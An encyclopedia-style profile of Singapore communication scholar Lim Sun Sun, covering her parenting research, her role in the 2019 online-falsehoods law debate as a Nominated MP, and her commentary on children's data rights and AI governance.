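# Lim Sun Sun on technology, AI and society in Singapore

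## Lim's career, research and public roles

Lim Sun Sun is Professor of Communication and Technology at Singapore Management University (SMU), where she studies how digital technology changes families, workplaces and public life. From 2018 to 2020 she sat in Singapore's Parliament as a Nominated Member of Parliament (NMP), an unelected, non-party member appointed by the president. Since 2022 she has written a monthly technology column for The Straits Times, the country's largest-circulation broadsheet. In Parliament and in print, Lim has taken positions on online falsehoods, children's data, the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and when people should do without AI.

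Lim earned her first degree from the National University of Singapore in 1995, then a master's (1998) and a doctorate (2003) in media and communication from the London School of Economics. According to Lim's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), she taught at the National University of Singapore from 2003 to 2016, then moved to the Singapore University of Technology and Design, where she headed humanities, arts and social sciences from 2017 to 2022. Most students there train as engineers or architects, and Lim rebuilt the humanities courses around questions they would face at work, including AI ethics. She joined Singapore Management University in 2022 as professor and vice president for partnerships and engagement.

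Lim entered public debate early in her career. In *A responsive and mindful voice from the academe*, an interview with a former student, San Pascual (2022), she recalled coming home from London to find people in food courts and on trains absorbed in their devices, and deciding that somebody ought to study it. Public worry about young people and the internet then led to invitations to sit on government committees, the first in 2005. Lim said that the committees showed her what policymakers needed to know and that she shaped her research accordingly. She has therefore worked close to government for most of her career, including when she criticised its bills.

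### What a Nominated Member of Parliament can do

Parliament created the NMP scheme in 1990, when the ruling People's Action Party (PAP) faced a single elected opposition member. The government wanted more independent voices in the chamber. In *Providing Independent and Non-Partisan Views*, Ho and Choo (2025) write that the idea was poorly received at first, with several PAP backbenchers speaking against the bill and then voting for it because the party whip required them to. Chiam See Tong, the lone opposition member, compared nominated members to fish out of water and told them to stand for election like everyone else.

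Members of the public and professional groups propose candidates for Nominated Member of Parliament (NMP). A select committee of Parliament chooses up to nine, and the president appoints them for two and a half years. NMPs may speak in any debate, introduce their own bills and vote on ordinary bills as other members do. The Constitution bars them from voting on constitutional amendments, budget and other money bills, motions of no confidence in the government and the removal of the president.

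Parliament of Singapore's *Nominated Members of Parliament* (2018) records that Lim was one of nine people whom the committee chose from 48 proposals. The appointment took effect on 26 September 2018 and ended in June 2020, about nine months early, when the president dissolved Parliament for a general election. The PAP had won 83 of the 89 elected seats in that Parliament, so an NMP's vote could not decide anything, but Lim had the right to put an argument on the record and make a minister answer it.

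### Studying technology in the home

Most of Lim's research belongs to a tradition called technology domestication, the study of how households bring a device or service into daily life, changing both it and themselves. Roger Silverstone and other media scholars in Britain developed the approach around 1990. They followed a new device through several stages, as a family acquired it, found a place for it in the house, fitted it into the daily routine and finally talked about it or showed it off to others. At each stage the researcher asks who decides, who objects and what rules develop around its use. Neighbouring families may use the same kind of tablet differently, one to keep a child occupied and the other for homework.

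Lim first studied families in Singapore, then middle-class homes in China and South Korea. She told San Pascual that Korea attracted her because it led Asia, and perhaps the world, in broadband, and so offered an early look at what other countries would become.

Researchers in this tradition rely on long interviews, if possible in the home, where they can see the study corner and hear the phone buzz. They can discover things that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire, and see how a sensible-looking tool goes wrong in use. They cannot determine how common these things are, because they study only a few families, all willing to let a researcher in. They also cannot establish cause. A mother may say that notifications from the school soured relations with her son, but researchers cannot observe the same family without the app. People also make their conduct sound better when they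 describe it to a professor. Such evidence supports claims that something happens and explanations of how, but gives much weaker support to claims about "most parents".

### *Transcendent Parenting*

The best-known product of this work is *Transcendent Parenting: Raising Children in the Digital Age* (Oxford University Press, 2020). Lim had a daughter in 2003 and a son in 2006, and Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Much of the daughter's childhood passed before smartphones. By the time the son reached kindergarten, class chat groups and messages from teachers had multiplied. The Straits Times' *Parenting perils of being always connected* (2020) retells an episode from the book in which the son's science teacher called from Singapore and woke Lim at 2 a.m. in Montreal, because the school bookshop had run out of a workbook and the teacher wanted Lim to find one.

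Transcendent parenting is Lim's term for parenting that mobile media extend in three ways. Parents overcome physical distance from their child, follow the child through every online and offline setting, from the classroom to the group chat, and parent without a break, in what Lim calls "timeless time". The idea overlaps with helicopter parenting, in which parents hover over children and clear obstacles from their path. But Lim describes practices that come with the technology and that schools and other parents soon expect of everyone, rather than a style that some parents adopt.

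Lim's team interviewed 70 parents, who had 163 children between them, face to face in their homes. Most of the research took place in Singapore, but Lim also drew on her earlier interviews in China and Korea and with Indonesian and Vietnamese students. In *When playground politics migrates online*, a blog post on the book, Lim reports that some parents carried on their children's quarrels in the class WhatsApp group, where other parents took sides, and the ill feeling spread to face-to-face meetings. Some warned the group about a "difficult" child without knowing that a condition led to the child's aggression. Lim told San Pascual that many parents would have liked to leave these groups but stayed for fear that their child would miss something. They muted the notifications and skimmed the messages later.

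School apps caused other problems. One mother questioned her son about every message from his teacher until he grew angry and withdrew from her, and she then made herself stop. A father e-mailed a teacher about a scuffle on the school field and attached a photograph of his son's small bruise. Lim objects that such interventions deny children the chance to settle a dispute or ask for something themselves. She proposes that schools issue an honour code for parents' chat groups, and that parents and teachers agree on how quickly anyone has to reply.

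Lim also found that parents with less schooling, time or skill with devices could not use the platforms where schools now post grades and homework, so they did not notice when a child was falling behind. This is perhaps the most useful finding for policy, because advice to "hold back a little" does not help families who are shut out by the same apps that overburden others. Lim wants teachers to contact these parents personally.

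One academic reviewer praised the book as clear, compact and vivid, and recommended it for teaching. The reviewer doubted Lim's claim that the findings are "universal", and wanted more on differences between Asian countries and between social classes, such as how the hired carers in these homes look after their own children's schooling. The reviewer also thought the book made too few recommendations.

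The doubt about universality seems right. The back-cover text, which Lim sent to fellow internet researchers in *New book*, presents the Singapore families as a way "to tell a global story". When Laddapong asked in *Sun Sun Lim on her book, Transcendent Parenting* whether the pattern was peculiar to Asia's middle class, Lim answered that others had noted it in cities in the Middle East and Europe, and that it had resonated with audiences of many nationalities. But audiences at parenting talks are a poor test, because, as Lim told San Pascual, the parents who most need such talks tend not to come.

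Laddapong also asked why the book rarely distinguishes mothers from fathers. Lim replied that she ​chose neutral wording deliberately, partly in the hope that inclusive language might encourage couples to share the work. That hope is reasonable, but the wording makes it hard to see which parent carries the burdens the book studies. Two years later, Lim told San Pascual that women in Asia bear much of the burden of caring for children and elderly parents.

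The follow-up *Digital parenting burdens in China* (Lim and Wang, 2024) drew on 90 interviews with parents in Beijing and Hangzhou, some before the Covid-19 pandemic and some during it, according to *Digital parenting burdens in China*, a University of Copenhagen notice for a talk on the book. Yang Wang had been Lim's doctoral student. The "punch-in culture" in the subtitle comes from a term for clocking in at work, which Chinese speakers now also use for posting daily proof online that a task is done. The study extends the evidence to a second country, though still to urban families.

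### *Humanising Technology*

Lim told Roy Choudhury (2025), in *Sun Sun Lim, VP (Partnerships and Engagement)*, that she dislikes leaving research findings in journals. By the end of 2022 her CV listed 77 opinion pieces, the oldest from 2007. *Humanising Technology: Reflections on Design, Ethics and Inclusion*, which World Scientific published in late 2025 (Lim dates it 2026), collects 50 of her pieces and is the fullest statement of her public views. Lim (2025), in *Humanising Technology*, arranges them in five chapters of almost equal length:

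- "Design and Datafication for Societal Gain", on product design and big data
- "Families & Growing (Tech) Pains", on digital parenting and the young
- "Ethical AI: Beyond Proclamations and Platitudes"
- "Learn, Unlearn, Relearn: W(h)ither Skills in the Digital Age", on education and retraining
- "Making Technology Work for Everyone", on social inclusion

The opening essay illustrates Lim's method. When Singapore's transport authority tried to replace a familiar stored-value fare card with a system called SimplyGo, commuters protested. Lim attributed this to a lack of trust. Whatever its technical merits, the new system did not reassure passengers that the gate had charged them correctly and that their remaining money was safe. The essay is a small example of domestication research, applied to commuters instead of a family, in which Lim judges a system's design by what it is like to live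 with.

The essays are about four pages each, which leaves room for an argument and an example but seldom for the evidence behind them. Lim told Roy Choudhury that she measures their success by "qualitative shifts", such as educators and policymakers beginning to think about fairness, though an outsider would find such shifts hard to check.

### Advisory roles

Lim sits on many committees, and the published lists of them differ slightly. The table gives the main ones, based on the 2022 CV, Singapore Management University's *Sun Sun LIM* (a staff profile, as of December 2025), Yeo's *NTUC sets up a labour research community to strengthen worker-related policies* (2024), and *Sun Sun Lim* (a member page of the International Panel on the Information Environment, IPIE).

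| Body | What it does | Lim's role and dates | Current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Literacy Council | Promotes media literacy and online safety to the public | Member, 2014–2016 | Probably; Singapore Management University lists Lim as serving in 2025 |
| Social Science Research Council | Steers and funds social science research in Singapore | Council member from 2020 | Doubtful; in the 2022 CV but absent from the 2025 profile |
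| SkillsFuture Research Advisory Panel | Advises on research for the national adult-training programme | Member; start date unpublished, not in the 2022 CV | Yes, as of December 2025 |
| NTUC Labour Alliance Co-laB (NTUC LAB) | Links 50 researchers and practitioners with the National Trades Union Congress to study jobs, skills and gig work | Member at the launch in September 2024 | Probably; its first programme runs for three years |
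| Singapore Computer Society | Professional body for the computing industry | Vice president of its women-in-technology chapter from 2021; also on the committee of its AI ethics and governance group | Yes, as of December 2025 |
| International Panel on the Information Environment | Assembles scientists worldwide to assess threats to the information environment | Panel scientist; dates unpublished | Listed, on an undated page |

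Lim's CV is least consistent about the Media Literacy Council. It lists her time on the council as 2014–2016 in one place and describes her as a serving member in another. She may have rejoined, or the biography may contain an outdated line.

Several of these bodies belong to the state or work closely with it, and public money has paid for much of Lim's research. The Social Science Research Council alone gave $2.1 million to a project on digital disruption at work and $8.5 million to a larger study on which Lim was one of the lead investigators. Both grants began before Lim joined the council. These ties get Lim a hearing, but they also mean she has something to lose if she quarrels with ministers.

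Lim also writes in her CV that she advises "leading technology companies" on product innovation, on trust and safety policies (the rules by which platforms deal with harmful content and conduct) and on public education. She does not name the companies or say whether they pay her. Because she has repeatedly called for technology companies to be held to account, readers would want to know whether she advises any of the companies she discusses. The work may well improve her arguments, because an adviser sees how a platform makes its decisions, but it could also soften them or influence which companies she criticises. Outsiders cannot judge this without knowing which companies she advises. SMU's 2025 profile does not mention the advisory work, so it is unclear whether she still does it.

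## Online falsehoods and children's data: Lim in Parliament

In January 2018 Parliament set up a select committee on "deliberate online falsehoods", the official term for what most people called fake news. The committee took 169 written submissions and produced a 279-page report (Shanmugam, 2019, *Second Reading Speech by Minister for Law, K Shanmugam*). The government then drafted the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), which lets ministers order false statements online to be corrected or removed. Lim made one of the submissions as a professor. By the time the bill reached Parliament, she was a Nominated MP and could speak on it.

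### The 2018 submission

Media literacy classes usually teach people to spot the signs of a false story and to check whether it is credible. Lim (2018), in *Submission to Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*, thought this useful but incomplete, because it leaves out why people make false stories in the first place. Some want political influence and others want money. Lim compared falsehoods to advertising, which people understand as an attempt to promote something. She wanted public education to teach people to ask four questions about a piece of news:

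- Who produced it?
- Which people or groups does it target?
- Who paid for it or supported it?
- Who benefits if you read or share it?

Lim counted advertising revenue, followers and public attention as benefits, and wanted campaigns to use real cases. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, later gave Parliament a good example, which Au-Yong (2019) reported for The Straits Times. Paul Horner, an American, ran at least 20 fake news sites and made at least US$10,000 a month from Google's advertising service. His case shows a limit of the four questions. Horner chose web addresses that tricked readers into thinking they were on mainstream sites, so a reader who asked who produced the story would probably have got the wrong answer.

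Lim described the aim as moving from functional literacy, the ability to use media and technology, to critical literacy, the ability to judge them. She argued that Singapore, having taught its citizens to read and write, should now treat media literacy as equally basic, from primary school to university. Her model was the advertising literacy campaigns of North America and Europe, which teach young people to question advertisers' claims. The evidence for that model is mixed. Lim cited a dissertation by Esther Rozendaal, a Dutch researcher who, with colleagues, has argued that children who understand what an advertisement is for often fail to use that knowledge while watching one. Adults may well have the same difficulty when scrolling through a newsfeed.

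The second half of the submission concerns technology companies. Platforms use secret algorithms to decide which stories each person sees, so readers cannot find out why a friend's newsfeed looks different from theirs or how the sorting plays on their own prejudices. Schooling cannot supply this information, because only the companies have it. Lim therefore wrote that the burden "cannot and must not always be pushed to consumers".

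Lim called for "a greater push for industry self-regulation". She said companies should explain their algorithms promptly and in plain terms, think harder about the effects of their designs, and limit the spread of misinformation by bots. The Media Literacy Council, on which she had served, would advise them on what to explain. She proposed no penalty for companies that failed to explain their systems and no outside check for misleading explanations.

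This is the weakest part of the submission, because a company that profits from exploiting people's biases against their interests, as Lim herself worried companies do, has little reason to tell its users how it does so. She cited an article by Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, who wanted platforms to let outsiders monitor what their algorithms promote. But she presented this as something "some critics have even argued" and did not adopt it.

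### How POFMA works

A minister may act under POFMA only if somebody has made a false statement of fact online and acting against it is in the public interest. The Act's list of public interests includes security, public health, friendly relations with other countries and public confidence in the government, and is not exhaustive. The Act does not cover opinion, criticism, satire or parody.

The government said it would mostly use correction directions, which leave a post up but attach a notice giving the facts as the government sees them. Ministers can also order removal. Anyone who receives an order must comply before asking the minister to cancel it, and must ask the minister before appealing to the High Court. Companies that disobey risk a fine of up to S$1 million, and individuals up to S$20,000 and a year in prison, according to Kok in *Singapore MPs vote overwhelmingly in favour of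 fake news law*.

### The debate of May 2019

Parliament debated the bill on 7 and 8 May 2019, mainly over whether the government or the courts should decide first. Shanmugam argued that the state had to answer a viral falsehood within hours, and that nobody could guarantee a judge in that time. He added that whoever made the statement would have a right to contest the case, so a hearing date would have to be set. He promised that appeals could be heard within nine days, with no court fees for the first three days of the hearing. He also said that the bill narrowed the government's powers, since the Broadcasting Act already let the regulator order the removal of objectionable material, even if it was true.

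S. Iswaran, then minister for communications and information, also doubted that any single authority could quickly judge falsehoods on subjects as varied as medicine, finance and security (*Speech by Minister S Iswaran during the Second Reading for POFMA Bill*, 2019). A minister can consult a whole ministry and must answer to Parliament.

The opposition Workers' Party wanted the courts to decide from the start. Its leader, Singh (2019), argued for this in *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* and suggested that duty judges could hear urgent applications. His predecessor, Low Thia Khiang, said that the bill made the minister both player and referee. The party's chairman, Sylvia Lim, pointed out that a citizen would have to prove a statement true without access to the government's information, and that the High Court could not consider on appeal whether an order had served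 the public interest.

The need for speed is a good reason to let a minister act first, but it does not explain why the order should stand until the recipient goes to court. The law could instead have required the government to seek a judge's approval within a few days.

Three of Lim's fellow NMPs, Anthea Ong, Irene Quay and Walter Theseira, accepted that ministers should decide but proposed four safeguards, which Malay Mail (2019) listed: guiding principles in the Act, public reasons for every order, faster appeals and an independent council. Quay explained that the council would review past orders. The amendments, printed in Parliament of Singapore's *Order Paper Supplement* (2019), would have required ministers to set out the true facts and their evidence as far as practicable. Shanmugam replied that a council would be bureaucratic bloat and that Parliament could do the council's work.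 PAP members voted down every proposed clause. The Workers' Party abstained on the amendments because, as Sylvia Lim said in her speech on the bill, they seemed to accept ministers as "arbiters of truth".

### What Lim asked for, and how she voted

Lim Sun Sun did not sign the three members' amendments, but the ministers' replies show that she made three requests of her own. She wanted a "tripartite" approach in which the state, technology companies and consumers shared the task, instead of relying on legislation alone. She also wanted independent advisory panels to guide ministers, and a "collaborative framework" for the government's dealings with the companies. On the first day of the debate, The Straits Times published her op-ed "A tripartite approach to tackling fake news – media tech companies, State, consumers". The word "tripartite" suits Singapore, where the government, employers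 and unions have settled wage policy together under that name for decades.

In her CV, Lim describes the issue she raised as "regulatory overreach in eradicating online falsehoods". She does not define the phrase, but the three requests suggest she was concerned that ministers would use the new powers too widely or without enough outside advice, and that the state would try to do by order what companies and readers could do better. Her objection was milder than the Workers' Party's, because an advisory panel leaves the minister in charge. It was also milder than that of the other three NMPs, because a panel that gives advice beforehand constrains a minister less than a council that publishes a judgement afterwards.

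The government politely agreed with Lim's requests but changed nothing. Shanmugam called the tripartite approach a fair point, then said that companies focused on profit could not be left to regulate themselves. On advisory panels, Iswaran answered that nothing in the bill prevented ministers from consulting outside experts. Lim had asked for panels that would guide ministers, but Iswaran left it to ministers to decide whether to seek advice. He conceded more on collaboration. His officials were writing codes of practice with the companies on fake accounts, political advertising and the ranking of false content, and would adapt them to each platform. These codes were binding, however, so they went well beyond self-regulation.

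Some members feared that ministers would misuse the powers. Iswaran replied that the regulator had issued only 39 take-down notices under the Broadcasting Act since 1996, fewer than two a year, which he said was "certainly not overreach". But he had just explained that the regulator found those powers too blunt, because using them could mean blocking a whole platform over one falsehood. Officials may have held back for that reason, so the figure offers less reassurance about POFMA, which was meant to give them powers that were easier to use.

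The bill passed by 72 votes to 9, with 3 abstentions. All nine Workers' Party members voted against it. Mothership's *Fake news law passed by 72 to 9 votes, with 3 abstentions* (2019) names the abstainers as Ong, Quay and Theseira. Kok adds that these three had supported the bill in an earlier round and that other NMPs were among the 72. Lim therefore almost certainly voted for the bill, unless she missed the vote, which took place after ten at night. Abstaining would not have changed the result, but it would have put her doubts on the record.

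Shanmugam had said that most orders would go to technology companies, but the early orders did not follow that pattern. A minister first used the law in November 2019, against a Facebook post by Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician. A month later, another minister used it against the opposition Singapore Democratic Party. Ministers issued dozens of orders in the first two years, far more than past use of the Broadcasting Act would have suggested. This frequent use supports the view that a convenient power needs a stronger check than voluntary consultation, though it does not prove abuse, since some of the statements were plainly false and many concerned Covid-19.

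In 2024 the Workers' Party still wanted the courts to approve POFMA orders, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*, while several experts called for independent fact-checking platforms. Such platforms would address some of the concern behind Lim's advisory panels. The same year Parliament banned digitally faked depictions of election candidates during campaigns. Under that law, the official who runs the election issues the orders instead of a minister. In her speech introducing the bill, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo cited a study in which more than six in ten Singaporeans worried about deepfakes at the next election.

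### Children's digital rights

In September 2019 Parliament amended the Children and Young Persons Act, the main law protecting minors from abuse and neglect. One of the changes raised the age limit for court protection of young offenders' identities from 16 to 18. Lim had called for better protection in 2015 and welcomed the change. But in a column for the online newspaper TODAY, *Protecting the digital rights of the young in Internet-saturated Singapore* (2019), she pointed out that the Act made no explicit provision for children's rights online. She cited a Google survey in which Singaporean children got their first connected device at age eight, two years earlier than the global average.

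Lim put privacy first among these rights, especially protection from companies that collect children's data for profit. Her main example was VTech, an electronic toy maker. An app for its toys collected children's names, contact details, photographs and audio recordings without telling their parents or getting their consent. VTech also failed to secure the data, and hackers broke in. In January 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined the company US$650,000. Lim calls VTech American, but it is based in Hong Kong.

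The case supports Lim's argument more strongly than she suggested. The FTC could act because a 1998 US statute requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 had no comparable rule for children. A Singaporean regulator could have pursued VTech for poor security or for failing to get consent, but only under provisions written for customers in general.

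Lim also argued that children need protection even from companies that look after their data properly. Such a company can still use the data to serve a child ever more tempting content, and leave parents and schools to deal with the resulting overuse. She described the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old whose family blamed the material about depression and suicide on her Instagram account. Instagram then promised to hide content about self-harm behind "sensitivity screens". Lim did not claim that Singapore had seen a comparable case, but she cited a YouGov survey in which a third of young adults there reported having harmed themselves, and asked for research into what they had been seeing online. She was right to ask for research, because the survey cannot show that social media caused any of the harm.

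Lim took her remedy from the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child, which in 2014 recommended that each country adopt a national framework to coordinate all its work on children's digital rights. She thought this would suit Singapore, where ministries are used to running joint programmes. She said only that the country "may need" to amend the Act in future. A government can accept a coordinating framework more easily than a new legal right, but the framework does not give children or parents a right they can enforce against a company.

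Singapore has since legislated more readily on harmful content than on children's data. A 2022 law lets the media regulator order social media services to block the worst material, including content that promotes suicide or the sexual abuse of children. The government's case for the bill, published by the digital ministry (MDDI), was that it had to be able to act on harmful content wherever it was hosted. A binding code introduced in 2023 requires the largest platforms to give children extra protection. In November 2025 Parliament passed an act that provides for an online safety commission to help victims and lets them sue those responsible, including platforms in some circumstances.

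In March 2024, the privacy regulator issued guidelines on how it interprets existing law on children's data. Companies generally need a parent's consent for children under 13, and should explain their terms in language a child can readily understand, which Lim had asked for in 2019. The guidelines create no new offence. None of these measures added digital rights to the Children and Young Persons Act.

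### Literacy, data and self-regulation

Lim continued to make the argument about literacy. She coined the term "invisible illiteracies" for skills that people lack even though they seem fluent with devices. A teenager who edits videos on a phone but cannot tell a paid endorsement from a friend's advice would be an example. Surveys that count smartphones or hours online miss such gaps, and a teacher who sees how quickly a pupil handles a tablet can miss them too. In June 2018 the government published its Digital Readiness Blueprint, a plan to give all residents access to technology and the skills to use it. Within days Channel NewsAsia ran Lim's commentary "Singapore's Digital Readiness Blueprint must also address 'invisible illiteracies'". In March 2019, during the annual budget debates, it published her "Three literacies to level up Singapore's disruption game".

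The government agreed with Lim that literacy was important. In the POFMA debate, Iswaran called a discerning public the "first and most important line of defence" and listed programmes by the national library, two ministries and the Media Literacy Council. But the list does not show whether people who attend these programmes become better at judging the news or learn who profits from a falsehood.

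Lim's CV also mentions "improvement in data sharing" among the causes she took up in Parliament and on committees. This matters for her case about platforms because outside researchers need data to test companies' explanations of their own algorithms. As a researcher, Lim would benefit from such access, but so would anyone who wanted to know whether a platform's explanation was true.

Lim's confidence in self-regulation seems to have weakened within eighteen months of the submission. In 2018 she had asked the companies to be open voluntarily. In the 2019 column on children she still wanted to "exhort" companies and urge them to write friendlier terms, but she also called for "introducing requirements for greater transparency" in how they collect data.

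By 2022 Lim was writing about legal responsibility. On 4 October, a month before Parliament passed the online safety law, The Straits Times published "Online safety and social media liability: Has the tide turned?", by Lim and her colleague H. E. Chew. "Online safety rules must be matched by public education", written with Chew and Carol Soon, followed on 15 November. The first title, a question, does not commit Lim to making platforms liable. The second takes rules as given and presents education as a necessary addition to them, so she had at least moved from self-regulation to a mixture of law and literacy. She still saw a role for explanation by the companies. That December she published "Deepening Digital Literacy through Algorithmic Explainers" with the Tech for Good Institute, a policy group that began with money from the ride-hailing company Grab.

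## From guidelines to duties: Lim on AI ethics and governance

Lim was asking who should be responsible for the effects of technology well before she entered Parliament. At first, her answer was mainly the people who build it. In an April 2016 essay for The Straits Times, which NUS News' *Online values, Ai and AI* (2016) summarises, she argued that technology is never neutral, however mechanical its logic seems, so Singapore's designers, engineers and programmers had to build their society's most important values into it. Over the next decade she came to rely less on conscience and more on rules, though the shift was not steady.

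### Guard rails for big data

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The select committee on online falsehoods was just finishing its hearings, and Lim argued in *Why ethical guard rails are vital* that the two subjects were connected. Technology companies had quietly collected data on people's behaviour and used it to build algorithms that favour alarming or extreme content because it sells advertising. Such systems help false stories spread, but the data has other uses too. A traveller who looks up a trip to Poland gets offers of cheap hotels in Warsaw. Lim warned that the same data could help a company overcharge that traveller for insurance.

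Lim wanted companies to spell out their principles for collecting and using data, and to write them into industry codes of conduct. She also wanted a regulatory framework with "greater scrutiny and oversight", and changes to how engineers are trained. Humanities and social sciences made up 22 per cent of the curriculum at her university, and she gave examples of decisions for which graduates might need them. An engineer designing a fitness tracker has to decide how closely it tracks the wearer's location, while a colleague writing the app has to decide how far to share health data with third parties for diagnosis or marketing.

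The example was topical because, two months earlier, a student had noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the app Strava showed the outlines of military bases. But a young engineer seldom decides alone whether a company sells health data. Managers make that decision, and Lim had just explained how advertising revenue influences them. Her guard rails therefore depend on the regulatory framework, which she left vague, naming no law, regulator or penalty.

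### Smart lamp posts

A local example soon came from GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, which planned to mount cameras and sensors on lamp posts. A graphic in The Straits Times (2018) showed how they would detect anyone riding a scooter or bicycle on a footpath at more than 15km/h and alert the authorities. The network might also include facial recognition, according to Daily Sabah's *Singapore to test facial recognition on lampposts stoking privacy fears* (2018).

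Newspaper readers wrote in for and against. Rebecca Lim replied for the Prime Minister's Office in *Govt takes data security personal privacy seriously* that the government had no plans to use the sensors to score citizens or police their morals. She added that the new Public Sector (Governance) Act made it a crime for officials to misuse data.

On 19 April 2018 The Straits Times published "Smart rules needed to govern smart lamp posts", by Lim Sun Sun and Roland Bouffanais, an engineering professor at her university who became a regular co-author. That August, in AsiaGlobal Online's *The Science and Sensibilities of Smart Cities*, they accepted that lamp-post cameras help the police. But they expected sensors to become less conspicuous and far more numerous, until a city could follow every step a person took in public. Somebody, they argued, would have to keep the data secure and decide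 who else could use it. The software that analysed it would also need ethical rules, which computer scientists had barely begun to discuss.

Lim did not oppose sensors in principle. *When sensors make sense* (Lim, 2019) begins with a system that few people would mind, which detects animals near a road and flashes a warning to drivers.

The lamp post project turned out smaller than either side expected. In *Update on LaaP*, Teo Chee Hean (2022) told Parliament that the idea was technically feasible, but that the government would convert all lamp posts only if it found large-scale uses that justified the cost. Agencies could share the data for purposes listed in the Act, and an official who misused it risked a fine of up to S$5,000, two years in prison or both. Officials therefore had a definite duty not to misuse the data, but that duty doesn't help a resident who objects to a use the Act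 allows.

### National ethics councils

In June 2018 the government announced an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data. Bouffanais and Lim welcomed it in *Keep an eye on AI and Big Data* (2018), an essay for The Business Times. They argued that AI had become too complicated for policymakers and general guidelines, so governments needed experts who could assess particular systems. Deep learning software, which learns patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, could make mistakes that nobody noticed. Biased data could also lead algorithms to treat some groups unfairly in decisions about jobs, college places or insurance rates. Someone whom the system wrongly rejects has almost no recourse, and the company may never learn of its mistake.

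Bouffanais and Lim exaggerated how hard such errors are to find. Their description of deep learning as programming itself is not quite right, since people still choose the data, the goal and the tests. An auditor who cannot follow the inner workings of a hiring system can still compare how often it rejects equally qualified men and women. But the auditor needs a right to run that test. The two wrote that states "must move beyond mere guidelines", yet they proposed an advisory council, which cannot grant that right.

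Bouffanais and Lim (2019) went a little further that January in *AI, Big Data, IoT*, an essay for the French newspaper La Tribune, urging all countries to set up ethics committees whose members would also propose new regulatory frameworks. France created a national committee on digital ethics in May 2024, the first country to do so according to CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024). CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) announced its twenty members, who come from fields including law, philosophy, health and industry. The essay probably had little influence on this decision, since France had been running a pilot committee since 2019.

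### The Model Framework and Lim's question

Singapore's council began by advising on guidelines. In January 2019 the government released its Model AI Governance Framework as a voluntary tool, according to *Singapore releases Asia’s first Model AI Governance Framework for public consultation* (2019), a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. Under the framework's principles, AI should put people first, and its decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair. *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), from the country's privacy regulator, PDPC, turns these principles into advice on internal governance, decision-making, operations and customer relations.

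The advice on decision-making is the most concrete. A company estimates how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. If both are low, as when an online shop recommends products, the software can decide alone. If the harm could be severe, a person should make the final decision. The method is sensible, but the company makes the estimate itself and has a financial interest in keeping it low.

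Lim raised the guidelines during the budget debates of March 2019. In *Response by Minister S Iswaran at the Committee of Supply Debate*, Iswaran (2019) said she would be "happy to note" that his ministry was working with the advisory council, sector regulators and trade associations to promote the framework. His answer suggests that she had asked how the government would get companies to use it. He gave no target and mentioned no consequence for companies that ignored the framework. In the same speech he defended the exemption of public agencies from the Personal Data Protection Act, saying that other rules held them to the same or higher standards.

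Some companies might have accepted more than guidelines. Sidhu and Azmi (2019), in *Singapore’s AI governance framework aimed at human-centric solutions*, reported that 56 per cent of executives in Asia thought governments should regulate AI. The government preferred to make the guidelines easier to follow. In January 2020 it updated them and added a self-assessment guide and a set of examples, including an anti-money-laundering system at DBS Bank, as Computer Weekly reported. That March Leon Perera, an opposition MP, asked whether binding rules would follow. The Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI, 2020) replied that it had no immediate plans for new laws and that AI was "still nascent".

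Lim had left Parliament by December. On the 16th, she and J. Chan published "Moving AI ethics beyond guidelines" in The Straits Times. The title echoes the phrase she and Bouffanais used in 2018, before Singapore had any AI guidelines.

### "Data dregs"

By 2022 Lim was arguing that technology companies had a duty to share their data, a case she and Bouffanais made in the journal *AI and Ethics*. If data is the new oil, they argued, the companies hold the premium grade, with detailed records of where people go, what they buy and whom they talk to. Governments, universities and think tanks must make do with "data dregs", their term for data that is smaller in scale, narrower in scope, shorter in duration and lower in resolution. In the pandemic, Amazon and Alibaba could see at once what customers needed, while many governments had to piece together people's movements from sources such as public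 transport records.

The article is a short argument with no new data. Lim and Bouffanais connect the imbalance to AI ethics through accountability, arguing that regulators struggle to judge algorithms when companies keep both the data and the design secret. University researchers have to satisfy ethics boards and peer reviewers, and could raise standards if they had access to the data. Lim and Bouffanais consider voluntary schemes such as the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, piecemeal and too favourable to the companies. They want governments to mandate some sharing, along the lines of existing "open data" projects.

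Privacy is the main difficulty. Records of people's movements can identify them even without names, because few people share both a home and a workplace with anyone else. Lim and Bouffanais replied that researchers had already used anonymised phone records from the operator Orange to study lockdowns. But sharing data with universities differs from sharing it with the state, which can arrest people. Lim and Bouffanais acknowledged in a note that governments' use of patients' location data had led to discrimination against gay people in Seoul and Africans in Guangzhou, but set no limits on what a government could do with the data it received. The European Union has since adopted a narrower duty, under which the largest platforms must give approved researchers data for studying certain risks to society.

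### Trust in contact tracing

Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, had recently shown why such limits matter. It used a phone app or a token to record who had been near whom, and the government had said it would use the data only for contact tracing. But on 4 January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (*In TraceTogether We Trust*, Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review). Teo and Harjani (2021), in *Smart Nation*, called this an unexpected U-turn and described strong public reactions. Within a month Parliament passed a law restricting police use to serious crimes such as murder and terrorism.

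Tan and Lim (2022), in *Communicative strategies for building public confidence in data governance*, studied how the government handled public resistance to the app and token. They judged that it did badly by the standard of dialogic communication, in which an organisation listens to the public and changes its plans in response. The government met complaints about "Big Brother" surveillance mainly by issuing information from the top down, which they thought typical of Singapore's technocratic style. They wanted officials to find out what worried people, involve them more and use their comments when writing data policy.

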